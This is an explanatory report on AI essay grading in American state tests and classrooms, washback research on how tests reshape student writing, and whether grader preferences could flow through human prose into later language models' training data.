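# How AI grading may change human writing, and through it the training data of later models

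## What is washback, and how could AI grading reach training data?

Washback is the influence of a test on how people teach, learn and perform. Applied linguists have mostly used the term for language exams, but it fits any test that people prepare for. In Texas and New Jersey, software now scores most of the essays that schoolchildren write for state tests, and some teachers use AI tools to grade classwork. If those systems reward a particular kind of prose, students may learn to write it. Some of what people write becomes training data for language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A grader's preference could therefore, in principle, affect how people write and, through their writing, how later models write. Researchers have studied parts of this process, but nobody appears to have traced it from start to finish.

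### What counts as washback

The usual definition of washback comes from the psychometrician Samuel Messick. In *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (1996), he defined it as what a test leads teachers and learners to do that they would not otherwise do, and that helps or harms learning. If a teacher set an essay every Friday before the exam existed and still does, those essays are not washback, however well they suit the exam. To find washback, a researcher therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the test, in practice by comparing classrooms before and after it arrives, or classrooms with and without it.

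If a state replaces its multiple-choice grammar questions with a written argument, a teacher who used to drill comma rules may have her class draft and revise arguments instead. This is positive washback, because students now prepare for the test by learning to write. Another teacher may notice that long essays with plenty of "furthermore" score well, and have his class memorize an opening paragraph that fits any topic. This is negative washback, because scores may go up without students arguing any better. Testers call the ability that a test is meant to measure its construct. Using the memorized paragraph is gaming, because it raises the score without showing the construct. The line between gaming and good writing can blur, since a few words like "furthermore" do help a reader follow an argument.

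High agreement between markers does not rule this out. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. The test is reliable because different markers would give the same score, but it is not a valid measure of writing because the score reveals very little about whether a child can write. Messick, quoted in *Washback in language assessment*, advised test makers to "seek validity by design as a likely basis for washback". If a test's score follows the skill it is meant to measure closely enough, teaching to the test also teaches that skill.

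### How software scores an essay

Older automated essay scoring software turns each essay into a list of numbers, such as its length, number of spelling errors, range of vocabulary, and word overlap with strong answers. It then finds the weights that best reproduce the scores people gave to a sample of essays on the same question. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted sum, something like score = a × length + b × vocabulary − c × errors. The software then applies those weights to essays that no person has read. It has no prose style of its own and predicts human scores from features that tend to accompany good marks.

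The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how one state sets up such a system. STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, is the exam taken across the state's public schools. Educators first agree on sample answers for each score point. The agency then trains the scoring engine on students' answers from a field trial and the scores people gave them. Before the engine goes into use, it has to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. In the live exam, the engine scores every English-language response first and estimates how likely each score is to match a person's. Borderline answers go to people, as do answers that have too few words, contain copied text, or use vocabulary absent from the training answers. At least 25 percent of responses go to people, whose scores override the engine's. Spanish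 responses are scored only by people.

An LLM grader, meaning one built on a large language model, receives the question, the rubric and the essay as text and produces a score as text. It may not need any graded answers to that question. Its scores depend partly on the rubric and partly on its training, so it can favor model-preferred style, meaning the features of prose that models produce more often, or score higher, than people do. It may also score text like its own higher than it deserves, which researchers call self-preference.

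Officials in Texas and New Jersey insist that their engines are not generative AI. In the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing and testified for the state in court, rejects the picture of people casually feeding answers to ChatGPT. Walter Stroup, a former education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the process is still the same, in that the system trains on existing examples and then rates new ones with no person in the loop. Both can be right, but Ho's distinction matters more here. An engine that imitates Texas scorers might well push students towards a formula, but there is no particular reason for that formula to resemble a chatbot's prose, as there would be with an LLM grader.

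Scoring also differs from feedback. A score comes after an essay is finished, so it can affect only the next one, by giving the writer an incentive to change. AI feedback gives comments or suggestions on a draft that the writer can use immediately, so it can change a student's writing even if she ignores her scores.

### How much writing AI grades now

Texas switched to its automated scoring engine in December 2023. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports an agency estimate that hand scoring would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. The number of scorers fell by roughly two thirds, though accounts of the totals differ. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported a drop from about 6,000 temporary scorers to fewer than 2,000, while The Austin Chronicle reported that the agency cut hiring by almost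 10,000, from about 15,000.

Software alone scored about 90 percent of student essays on New Jersey's 2025 state tests, a state spokesperson says in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. For the new tests of 2026, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, assumed that a quarter of responses would go to human scorers. The engines depend on human scoring. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that New Hampshire went back to human grading in 2024 because Cambium's engine had not been trained on the state's new writing prompts, even while the mix of machine and human scoring was spreading nationally.

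For other exams, the available count comes from Pearson, which sells automated scoring. Pearson lists 13 states that use it, along with the GRE and GMAT for graduate admissions, the GED for people who left school without a diploma, and TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The list does not show how much of each score comes from the software.

Test scores in Texas have serious consequences, and people there increasingly know that software scores the essays. The state took over four school districts in the months after October 2025 because of low scores. Requests to rescore written reading answers went from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026, by Menchaca's figures, and human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores in the latest round. These raised scores don't give the scoring engine's error rate, because districts choose which answers to send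 and human scorers had given 42 percent of the scores that went up. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the surge in requests to growing awareness of automated scoring. That awareness matters for washback because students can adapt to scores without knowing where they come from, but they have to know about the engine to write for it.

AI grading is much rarer in ordinary classwork. *Teaching for Tomorrow* (Gallup, 2025), a survey of over 2,000 American teachers, found that 60 percent had used some AI tool for work in the 2024–25 school year. Only 16 percent used one at least monthly to grade or give feedback, and 75 percent never did. Overall use has not grown much since. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) puts it at 59 percent for the following year, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*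 (Langreo, 2026) also finds it steady. AI grading could still have risen while overall use stayed flat. Schools mostly leave the decision to individual teachers. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports that 58 percent of teachers in a Gallup survey from February and March 2026 had no guidance on AI for grading and feedback.

CoGrader, an AI essay grader, claims more than 100,000 teachers as users and says its scores fell within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3 percent of 1,764 responses, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026). "Within one point" is a generous standard because the Texas essay rubric has only five points in total. On the state's short reading answers, which are scored 0, 1 or 2, a program that gave every student a 1 would always meet that standard.

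In Texas and New Jersey, at least, the AI graders with the most power over students are the least like chatbots. LLM graders have room to spread in classrooms, where most teachers don't yet use AI to grade.

### How prose becomes training data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a pretraining corpus, a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. It picks up the writing habits in that text, common ones more firmly than rare ones. Developers use a quality filter to score the documents they collect and keep only some of them, so a kind of grading happens at this stage too.

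Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but not necessarily to answer questions well. To improve its answers, developers record which of several outputs a person or a model judged better. They use this preference data to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. In the common version, if outputs A and B receive scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score high. If judges even slightly prefer tidy, signposted answers, the reward model can learn that preference and the training can amplify it.

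Some school assessment already has the same form. Christodoulou and Wheadon's company, No More Marking, uses Comparative Judgement, in which a judge looks at two pieces of student writing and picks the better one. For about a year, some of its judges have been AI.

### The four links

The proposed loop runs as follows.

1. AI graders reward certain features of prose.
2. Writers adapt to the reward.
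3. The adapted prose enters pretraining corpora, or the adapted taste enters preference judgements.
4. Later models, and the graders built on them, inherit the features.

Ruth, an invented student, is fifteen and writes an essay arguing that her town should keep its swimming pool open. It starts with the afternoon her brother learned to float and doesn't reach the town budget until halfway down. Her school's LLM grader gives it 3 out of 5. It gives a 5 to a friend's essay that states its thesis in the first sentence, then gives three reasons of equal length and a closing summary.

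The first link holds only if the grader favours that layout consistently. Even a consistent preference might be justified. Perhaps Ruth's essay was weaker, and a careful teacher would also have given it a 3. The loop could still run in that case, but it would spread decent advice.

The second link is that Ruth puts her thesis first in her next essay. For that to happen, she has to care about the score and have some idea what raised it. She can learn little from a bare 3, and more from her friend's essay. The link also requires Messick's counterfactual, that she would not have written this way without the AI grader. Many human teachers ask for the thesis up front, so she might have done it anyway. The habit also has to outlast the class. If she goes back to opening with her brother and the pool whenever nobody is scoring, the grader's effect ends there.

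The third link looks harder. The pool essay itself probably never enters a training corpus, because it sits in the school's grading software, where a web crawler cannot reach it. Ruth's later public writing, such as a letter on a local news site or years of forum posts, might enter one, but only if a crawler copies it and a quality filter keeps it. Ruth could also influence training data without publishing anything. At twenty-two she takes paid work comparing chatbot answers, and she picks the ones that put the thesis first, because by now that is what good writing looks like to her. This would matter only if her years of being graded shaped her choices and many other raters were like her.

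Ruth alone makes no difference to a model, so the fourth link requires that prose or judgements like hers make up enough of the training data to change what the model does, that the change survives later training, and that developers don't notice and correct it. A school must then use that model for grading. If all this happens, Ruth's young cousin might hand in an essay about the library that opens with a story and get a 3.

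An engine like the Texas one could influence its own training data through a shorter loop that involves no language model. The agency trains the engine on students' answers to new questions, and some of those students have already practised for it. But people still score those answers, which ties the engine to human judgment in a way that an LLM grader may not be.

### Three causes that leave the same trace

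Suppose a researcher in 2035 finds that people of Ruth's age put the thesis first far more often than their parents did. The cause could be writing for an AI grader, AI-assisted writing (where a model has written or rewritten part of the text), or exposure, since people who read AI prose all day may pick up its style without being graded or helped. Only writing for a grader is washback in Messick's sense. AI feedback is a borderline case. If Ruth reads a comment and revises in her own words, the text is still hers, but if she accepts a rewritten sentence, it becomes AI-assisted writing.

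All three can produce the same paragraph, so readers can seldom tell from a finished text which one produced it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to address the change, because if assistance accounts for all of it, taking AI graders out of schools would not undo it.

One Austin classroom shows two of the causes. Sarah Walker, an English teacher, told The Austin Chronicle that she moved her tenth graders back to pencil and paper when ChatGPT became common. She did this to prevent AI-assisted writing, and it had nothing to do with the exam. But she also thinks she had AI score one of their practice essays for STAAR, because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". This is washback on a teacher, since she would hardly have done it if the exam weren't graded by AI. People adapt to the grader they believe they have, so if the tool was a chatbot, her students were practising for the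 wrong one, because the state uses a different scoring engine.

Researchers also need to distinguish a shift in average style from a loss of variety. Suppose five students write sentences that average 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 words. If each student's average rises by four words, the group's mean rises from 18 to 22, but the students differ from one another as much as before. If all five settle on 18 instead, the mean stays the same and the differences disappear. This loss of differences between writers is called homogenization, and a study that reports only averages would miss it. A shift in the average changes the typical style that later models learn from their training data, while a loss of variety removes unusual writing from that data. The second risk is closer to the concern about model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-made text lose rare content and variety.

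## How much do tests change the way people write?

Critics complained as early as 1889 that exams narrow what schools teach, but for most of the following century hardly anyone went into classrooms to check. In 1993 the applied linguists Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall published "Does washback exist?", an article about the effect of tests on teaching and learning. They found only four studies, one of them their own. According to Brown's *The Washback Effect of Language Tests*, one of the other three, a Dutch study, found that complaints about multiple-choice tests were unjustified, while the other two, from Turkey and Nepal, reported benefits without looking into what had changed in class. The researcher Yoshinori Watanabe similarly counted more than 500 assertions about the effects of Japanese university entrance exams, but only 10 empirical studies.

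Researchers have done much more work since then, mostly on tests whose essays, if they have any, are marked by people. This work is evidence about the second link of the loop, that writers adapt to a grader. It also provides a baseline for AI graders, which matter here only if they change writing in ways that human graders don't.

### Fifteen hypotheses

Alderson and Wall broke the general claim into fifteen hypotheses that a researcher could check separately. The first two are that a test influences teaching and that it influences learning. Eight more concern what and how teachers teach and learners learn, how fast and in what order, and how deeply. One concerns attitudes towards these aspects of teaching and learning. Two others are that important tests have washback and that unimportant tests have none. The last two are that a test affects everyone and that it affects some people but not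 others.

The claim that a test changed how students write could refer to several different effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. The test might change the content of a writing class, so that the teacher assigns arguments instead of stories, or its method, so that she drills openings instead of discussing drafts. She might also rush through the course to leave February free for practice essays, or ask for one draft instead of three. Her students could come to hate writing even if their essays stayed the same.

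### Inside the classroom

After Sri Lanka introduced a new national English exam, Wall spent four years on a project to evaluate it. Brown reports that the exam had a considerable effect, some of it good and some bad, on the content of lessons and on the tests teachers wrote for their own classes, but little or no effect on how they taught or marked. Glover adds that teachers narrowed lessons to what the exam tested and spent more time on reading and writing. Alderson and Wall suspected that many teachers didn't know what good preparation would look like. A later thesis on speaking tests in Sri Lanka, *Washback effects of speaking assessment of teaching English*, found that a new assessment can change both lesson content and teaching methods, though to different degrees, and that teachers' training and classroom resources affect the result.

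Alderson then worked with Liz Hamp-Lyons on TOEFL preparation in the United States. They observed two teachers, each of whom taught both TOEFL and ordinary English classes. Alderson (1998) recalled the results in a talk to English teachers in Hungary. When the results for both teachers were pooled, the test seemed to have a clear effect. In TOEFL classes the teachers talked more, students took more practice tests and did much less pair work, and everybody laughed less. But the results differed by teacher. One gave far more tests in his TOEFL classes than in his ordinary ones, while the other never used class time for tests, and his TOEFL class laughed as much as his colleague's ordinary class. They concluded that the teachers differed from each other at least as much as the TOEFL classes differed from the ordinary ones.

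Class size complicates the comparison too, since ordinary classes had 12 to 16 students and TOEFL classes had up to 30. When the researchers asked a wider group of teachers what they liked most about teaching TOEFL, many said they didn't have to plan lessons or mark homework. Some of the apparent influence of a test may just be teachers putting in less effort.

Watanabe examined the common belief that Japanese schools teach English through grammar and translation because university entrance exams demand it. He observed two teachers at private exam-preparation schools preparing students for exams with and without that emphasis. According to Allan (2020), one translated and explained structures whatever the exam, while the other did so more when the exam called for it. Watanabe attributed the difference to the teachers' beliefs, their education and how they had learned English themselves. Mulvey's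 *A Myth of Influence* reviews a larger body of research that casts doubt on whether these exams cause Japanese schools to teach reading the way they do.

The TOEFL study and Watanabe's each covered only two teachers, so they can show that a test doesn't affect everyone alike, but not what share of teachers it affects. They also provide little evidence on whether any change lasts, which matters because the loop depends on graded students carrying their habits into public writing. Brown's survey has evidence on both sides. Before a national test of Arabic in Israel, teachers stopped covering new material and replaced textbooks with worksheets identical to earlier tests, but they went back to normal after the test. An earlier study by Watanabe found that exam preparation seemed to widen the range of strategies students used, and that this was still true a year later.

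### Why the effect varies

Anthony Green, another applied linguist, built a model to explain why some tests have strong washback and others have very little. According to *Washback in language assessment*, the direction of washback depends mainly on overlap, or how closely the test matches what students are supposed to learn. No test matches completely. A 40-minute essay doesn't test the ability to revise over several days, and it may reward gaming, such as a memorized opening. Essay exams require people to write, unlike multiple-choice grammar tests, but Green warns in *IELTS Washback in Context* that they can still encourage narrow strategies like this.

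The strength of washback, a test's effect on teaching and learning, depends on how important and how difficult people think the test is. In Hungary, for example, almost every student passed the school-leaving exam, and Alderson argued that an exam everybody passes is unlikely to have much effect on teaching. An exam that seemed impossible to pass would presumably have little effect either, since nobody would see the point of preparing.

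The model also explains how people can respond differently to the same test if their values, knowledge of the test and resources differ. As in Sarah Walker's Austin classroom, they respond to the test as they perceive it. Xie and Andrews, in *Do test design and uses influence test preparation?*, studied more than 870 people taking a national English test in China. The test takers' views of the test's design and of how others would use the scores both influenced how they said they prepared, though the researchers couldn't tell which mattered more.

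Green applied the model to IELTS, an English exam that many universities use for admissions. Test-takers write an essay giving their opinion on a general topic, whereas university essays usually depend on reading, so the two only partly overlap. In his study of writing courses for future university students, teachers worked on some parts of the test more than others. They believed that concentrating on the test would help, but Green found no substantial benefit over a broader course in academic English.

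This matters for the loop because people can reshape their writing around a test without getting much in return. They may be following what teachers and textbook writers believe more than what graders reward. If so, students' prose might reflect a grader's preferences poorly, because they would be copying what they had heard about the grader.

Even when scores rise, the gain may not extend beyond the test. Green describes a pattern that the psychometrician Robert Linn noticed in school systems. Scores on a new test start low and climb as teachers and students get used to it. When another test replaces it, scores fall and then climb again.

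### Formulaic essays before AI

These studies mostly recorded what happened in lessons and what scores students got. American state writing tests give more direct evidence of how students wrote, especially tests from the years when people scored all the essays.

Hillocks (2003), in *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing*, compared five states with very different tests. He and his assistants drew on more than 350 people, including teachers, administrators and state officials. Illinois gave students 40 minutes to respond to a prompt with no information about the topic. Texas used similar prompts but allowed most of a school day. New York supplied texts to write about for three of its four essays, and Kentucky collected a portfolio of pieces students had worked on for a year or more. In interviews, nearly 55 percent of teachers and administrators in Texas and 72 percent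 in Illinois concentrated on formulaic writing, mainly the five-paragraph theme. Only 6 percent of teachers in Kentucky and 5 percent in New York mentioned teaching any such formula.

The formula could be very specific. One version in ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* starts with a three-sentence introduction that restates the prompt and ends with a thesis naming three points. Three body paragraphs take up those points in order, each with a topic sentence and four or five sentences of discussion, one of which must be compound. The conclusion restates the thesis and the prompt. A third-grade teacher told Hillocks that her class used "first, next, last" to make sure they wrote three body paragraphs, and that "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" One elementary school had considered introducing the formula in kindergarten by having children say that they had three reasons for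 something.

Hillocks blames the prompts and the sample essays that states published to show what each score meant. Most people could not argue well about compulsory community service in 40 minutes with no facts in front of them, so students learned to fill the page with general opinions. The Texas guide presented one paragraph against compulsory service as a "fully elaborated" reason. Hillocks found five supporting claims in it but only one piece of evidence, the writer's $350 a month in car and insurance payments for a Nissan sports car. Teachers who studied the guide could reasonably conclude that adding claims would raise the score and that evidence was optional.

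His comparison also casts doubt on the idea that high stakes drive washback. The test had serious consequences in Texas and slight ones in Illinois, yet teaching to a formula was more common in Illinois. Perhaps the 40-minute limit mattered more than the stakes. But the comparison covers only a few states, which differed in many other ways, and the percentages come from interviews, not from counts of essays.

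Other research also suggests that the form of a test affects how writing is taught. *What Teachers Say About Different Kinds of Mandated State Writing Tests* (O'Neill, Murphy and colleagues, 2005) surveyed high school teachers in three states that tested writing differently: California used multiple-choice questions, Georgia a timed essay and Kentucky a portfolio. Teachers in the three states differed significantly in the kinds and length of writing they assigned, the number of drafts they asked for and the time they gave. The paper also cites earlier work by Murphy that comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. When one assessment replaced its essay with multiple-choice questions, teachers spent less time on writing and more on grammar, and commented more on grammar in students' work.

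Portfolios avoided the formula in Kentucky but had their own weakness. O'Neill and colleagues recount a study in which the pressure to produce good portfolios in the 1990s encouraged "a form of dishonesty among both teachers and students", and schools accepted portfolios despite doubts about where some of the texts had come from. Now that chatbots are available, portfolios may be the format most open to AI-assisted writing, even though they best resist formulaic teaching.

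In 2009, Florida found memorized phrases in test essays from 49 schools in 12 districts, Education Week (2009) reported. Examples from fourth graders include "one quintessential, supersonic day" and "a kaleidoscope of colors encircled me". The state had flagged only four schools the year before, though part of the increase may be due to officials urging scorers to look out for such phrases. Two people scored each essay at the time, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Assessment Archive*, so students can produce strange, interchangeable prose even without machine grading.

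Florida then changed its scoring in 2012. Scorers paid more attention to correct English and expected plausible support instead of "contrived statistical claims", according to the Florida Department of Education's *FCAT Writing Scores*. Students had evidently been making up numbers. The pass rate fell from 81 percent to 27 percent, and the state board partly reversed the change (Vasilinda, 2012, *FCAT Writing Score Changed*). The fall resembles Linn's pattern, in which skills fitted to one test don't carry over to the next. But we can't tell from it how much of the earlier writing was formula, because the state tightened several standards at once and also went from one scorer per essay back to two.

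Teaching can also change prose for the better. Hillocks advised a high school near Chicago that spent five or six weeks teaching ninth graders to argue from evidence. Before and after the course, students wrote about a security problem at a school or a mall, using tables of statistics and statements from people involved. Raters who didn't know which essays came first scored them on evidence and reasoning, and the average gain was more than 1.2 standard deviations. Some of the gain may reflect another year of school, and the course taught exactly what the raters were looking for. Still, positive washback would look like this, with a test that gives students facts and a rubric that rewards using them.

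### What this predicts for AI graders

The essay that earned Ruth's invented friend a 5 would have been ordinary schoolwork in Illinois around 2000. Finding that students with AI graders write five-paragraph themes therefore doesn't show an effect of AI. The right comparison is with students who have the same prompts and rubric but human graders. Stronger evidence would be a habit that human scorers never rewarded, such as a phrase that is common in chatbot prose and rare in older school essays.

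The blogger terryu argues in *Writing Instruction* that automated scoring in Texas turns good writing into the five-paragraph essay, because a "cookie cutter approach" makes the software less likely to go badly wrong. Automated scoring may be one cause now, but Hillocks found the formula well established in Texas when people still scored the essays. If the main causes are the prompts and the sample essays, then replacing only the scorers with software may change little.

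The older research also gives reasons to expect uneven effects. Teachers can teach essay layout directly, and the Sri Lankan results suggest that tests affect this sort of content more easily than teaching methods. But some teachers will respond to an AI grader and others won't, as with Watanabe's two teachers. Students will act on what they think the AI rewards, and they may be mistaken.

That last prediction is weaker when an AI grader can comment on every draft. A teacher with 150 students would need 75 hours to spend ten minutes on each of three drafts per student, so she probably won't do it, but software can do it in minutes. Ruth could submit her swimming pool essay, move the thesis to the top, and submit it again to see whether the score goes up. She wouldn't have to rely on her teacher's theory of what examiners like, and after twenty tries she might know what raises the score better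 than her teacher does. In the classroom studies, students learned about the test through their teachers, which was a major reason why effects varied. Without that step, students could adapt faster and more uniformly. Classroom scores usually matter less than state exams, which reduces the pressure to adapt, although adaptation occurred in Illinois despite low stakes.

The analogy's other weakness is that one model can serve many schools. Ruth will write for several English teachers before she graduates. One might love a slow opening and another might cross it out, so she learns that readers differ. If the same model grades her work in every class, she faces the same preferences each year, and so does a student a thousand miles away. State tests already had some of this effect, since every teacher in Texas could study the same sample essays. But those samples left much to individual scorers,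 whose quirks would partly cancel out across thousands of essays, while a single model's would not.

How much AI grading changes the way students write will depend on choices schools and companies make. Teachers can give an LLM grader their own rubrics, and different products may use different models. A company may also replace its model over the summer, and if the new one gives high scores to a different kind of writing, students will have to work out again how to score well.

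## What do AI graders reward?

If one model grades Ruth's essays for years, the features it rewards matter a lot. The first link of the loop requires AI graders to consistently reward some features of prose more than a careful human reader would. Many grading errors don't do this. Students can't learn from random errors, and a grader that takes a point off every essay gives nobody a reason to write differently. The relevant quantity is how much the score changes when a writer changes one feature of her prose and nothing else. Only a few studies measure it directly.

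### When polish stands in for reasoning

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the quality a tester cares about from a measurable stand-in for it. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his example of diction. A computer couldn't tell whether a word was apt, but it could count words that weren't on a list of common ones, and students with good diction probably use more of these less common words. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves. Someone with a full library is probably well read, but interior decorators also buy books in bulk for display.

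A scorer can be accurate and still go wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose people score essays by averaging marks for polish and reasoning, each out of 6, while the software can measure only polish. The software trains on the first four essays below.

| Writer | Polish | Reasoning | Human score | Software score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Student B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
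| Student C | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Student D | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Chatbot | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

Among the students, the best way to predict an essay's score from polish alone is to set it equal to the polish. The software is never off by more than half a point, and it is too high as often as too low. But the same software overrates a chatbot's flawlessly polished essay with ordinary reasoning by 1.5 points, because the chatbot's polish doesn't come with the good reasoning that accompanied it among the students.

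The scoring software created the wrong incentive even before the chatbot arrived. One more point of polish raises the overall score by half a point when people score, but by a full point when the software does, because polish is also credited for the reasoning that usually comes with it. Better reasoning alone does not raise the software's score, so a student preparing for it would gain more from proofreading than from improving her reasoning, even though the software's scores for her class look fine.

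### Nonsense essays and AI-written essays

In 2014 Les Perelman, of MIT, and three undergraduates built an extreme test of this weakness. Their BABEL Generator turned one to three keywords into about 500 words of nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay included the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman submitted 38 of the essays to a practice site for the GRE, the graduate admissions exam. E-rater, the scoring engine of ETS, which runs the GRE, gave 16 of them a 6, the top score. Fourteen of those were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman had made the long essays by interleaving paragraphs from two shorter ones.

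Two of e-rater's features help explain why length matters. E-rater measures organization as the logarithm of the number of discourse units (roughly, paragraphs) and development as the logarithm of their average length. The number of units times their average length is the length of the essay, so with equal weights the two features would add up to the logarithm of the word count, however well the writer organized the essay.

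ETS has looked for such weaknesses too. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) led to warning flags in later versions of the software, and ETS eventually added a flag for BABEL essays. Perelman replied that students couldn't run his generator in an exam anyway, but they could memorize long words and pad their paragraphs. It is less clear how much that would help them, since an ETS study he cites found only a modest gain from replacing 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones. The GRE also combines e-rater with human ratings, so a nonsense essay would have to get past a human rater.

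AI-written essays are a more realistic test because they make sense. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models each write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions. Both e-rater and professional GRE raters, who didn't know that AI had written any of the essays, scored all 2,000. e-rater's average score was higher than the human average for every model. GPT-4o's essays averaged 4.67 from people and 5.32 from e-rater. People gave 39 percent of them a 4 or lower, but e-rater gave every one a 5 or a 6. The gap between the averages was smallest for Gemini, at 0.30 points, and largest for the original Llama, a weak model from 2023 whose essays averaged 1.82 from people and 4.04 from e-rater.

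Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, gives an explanation of the result that fits the table above. Students who write accurate, well-organized prose often reason better too, so an engine trained on their essays can treat good prose as a sign of good reasoning. AI text is polished but not necessarily well reasoned. Hao, who directs research at ETS, says this doesn't mean e-rater is flawed, because generative AI has undermined an assumption that used to hold. That defense is reasonable for exams taken without chatbots, but it is a weaker answer to worries about washback, since students can also learn to polish their prose without learning to reason better.

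The study also makes feature-based engines look more like LLM graders. E-rater rewards few errors, long words and plenty of developed paragraphs. Chatbot prose has all of these, so an engine built to imitate human scorers can still favor it. Students who write for such an engine could move closer to chatbot style in those respects without ever using a chatbot. The engines in Texas and New Jersey may use different features, so this result doesn't show what they reward.

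### How closely LLM graders agree with people

An LLM grader doesn't have to rely on a fixed list of features, and it can respond to the argument itself. Researchers usually check such graders by comparing their scores with human ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies that did this. The most common measure was quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK:

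QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. QWK squares the size of each disagreement, so one two-point disagreement counts as much as four one-point disagreements. Some studies instead report correlation, which is a less strict measure. A grader who scored every essay two points lower than human graders did would correlate perfectly with them without ever giving the same score.

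The QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many fell below 0.70, the level that testing researchers prefer for automated scoring. Within a single study, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. An overall figure for how well LLM graders agree with people would therefore mean little. Newer models and detailed rubrics seemed to help, but most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now far behind. The set-up also matters. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on 48 published GRE practice essays. When separate graders handled argument, vocabulary and grammar and another combined their results, QWK rose from 0.59–0.69 to 0.71–0.81.

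Human scores are also an unreliable standard. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM scores on Estonian trial exams tended to fall within the range of human scores. That range can be wide. In Estonia's real upper secondary exam of 2024, 8.5 percent of 7,672 essays needed a third marker because the first two markers' scores were more than 30 percent apart. Of the 96 students who appealed, 60 percent got a higher score.

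### Same content, different style

Researchers can find out which features of an essay affect its score by changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed. Agreement figures don't show this. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, used this method with 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and argumentative essay writing. They wrote a good answer to each in standard academic English, then rewrote it in three ways: with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal algebra answer ended "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every answer from 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

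In essays, both models penalized all three changes anyway. Llama deducted 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar mistakes. Qwen deducted 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve combinations of model, subject and style showed a statistically significant penalty, 0.40 points from Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A model can check whether the answer to an equation is right, but the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording.

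This is the most direct evidence here for the first link, because it measures how much a student could gain by changing only her style. If Ruth wrote the way she talks, she could gain more than a point out of ten by making the same argument formally. A teacher might not be able to protect her by adding "ignore style" to the grading instructions.

The experiment was limited to two models from 2024 and 20 essay questions, and the researchers wrote the answers themselves. It is hard to make an essay informal without also making its argument a little vaguer, so some of the penalty may be deserved. No human graders scored the rewritten versions under the same instructions. Teachers were asking for formal standard English, which chatbots write by default, long before chatbots existed, and they might also struggle to ignore style. If so, an LLM grader would only continue a pressure that students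 already face.

### Harsh graders and biased graders

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on nearly 40,000 student essays that people had scored. One dataset came from American students in grades 6 to 10, and two came from learners of English. On the American essays, which had a single overall score from 1 to 6, the best model was Llama 3.1 70B. With the full rubric, its scores averaged 0.05 points below the human ones, and its agreement with them, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.60.

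The results were more uneven when the model scored each aspect of writing separately. In one of the learner datasets, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, the same model scored grammar and conventions such as punctuation each about a point too low. It scored cohesion, or how well the parts of the text connect, only 0.12 too low. In the other learner dataset, it scored content slightly too high. These figures come from short instructions that only named each aspect, which usually worked better than a full rubric when the model had to score several aspects at once. The instructions didn't mention that the writers were learners, so the model may have held them to a native speaker's standard.

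This grader's low grammar scores don't necessarily push students towards flawless grammar, because a grader can mark everyone's grammar a point too low without rewarding improvement any more. The model's grammar scores also varied less than the human ones, so a real improvement could even have earned less from the model than from a person. Jadhav and colleagues showed an incentive by comparing two versions of the same answer, whereas an average difference from human scores shows only how harsh the grader is. AI graders aren't always harsher, either. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper that found AI typically more generous than human markers.

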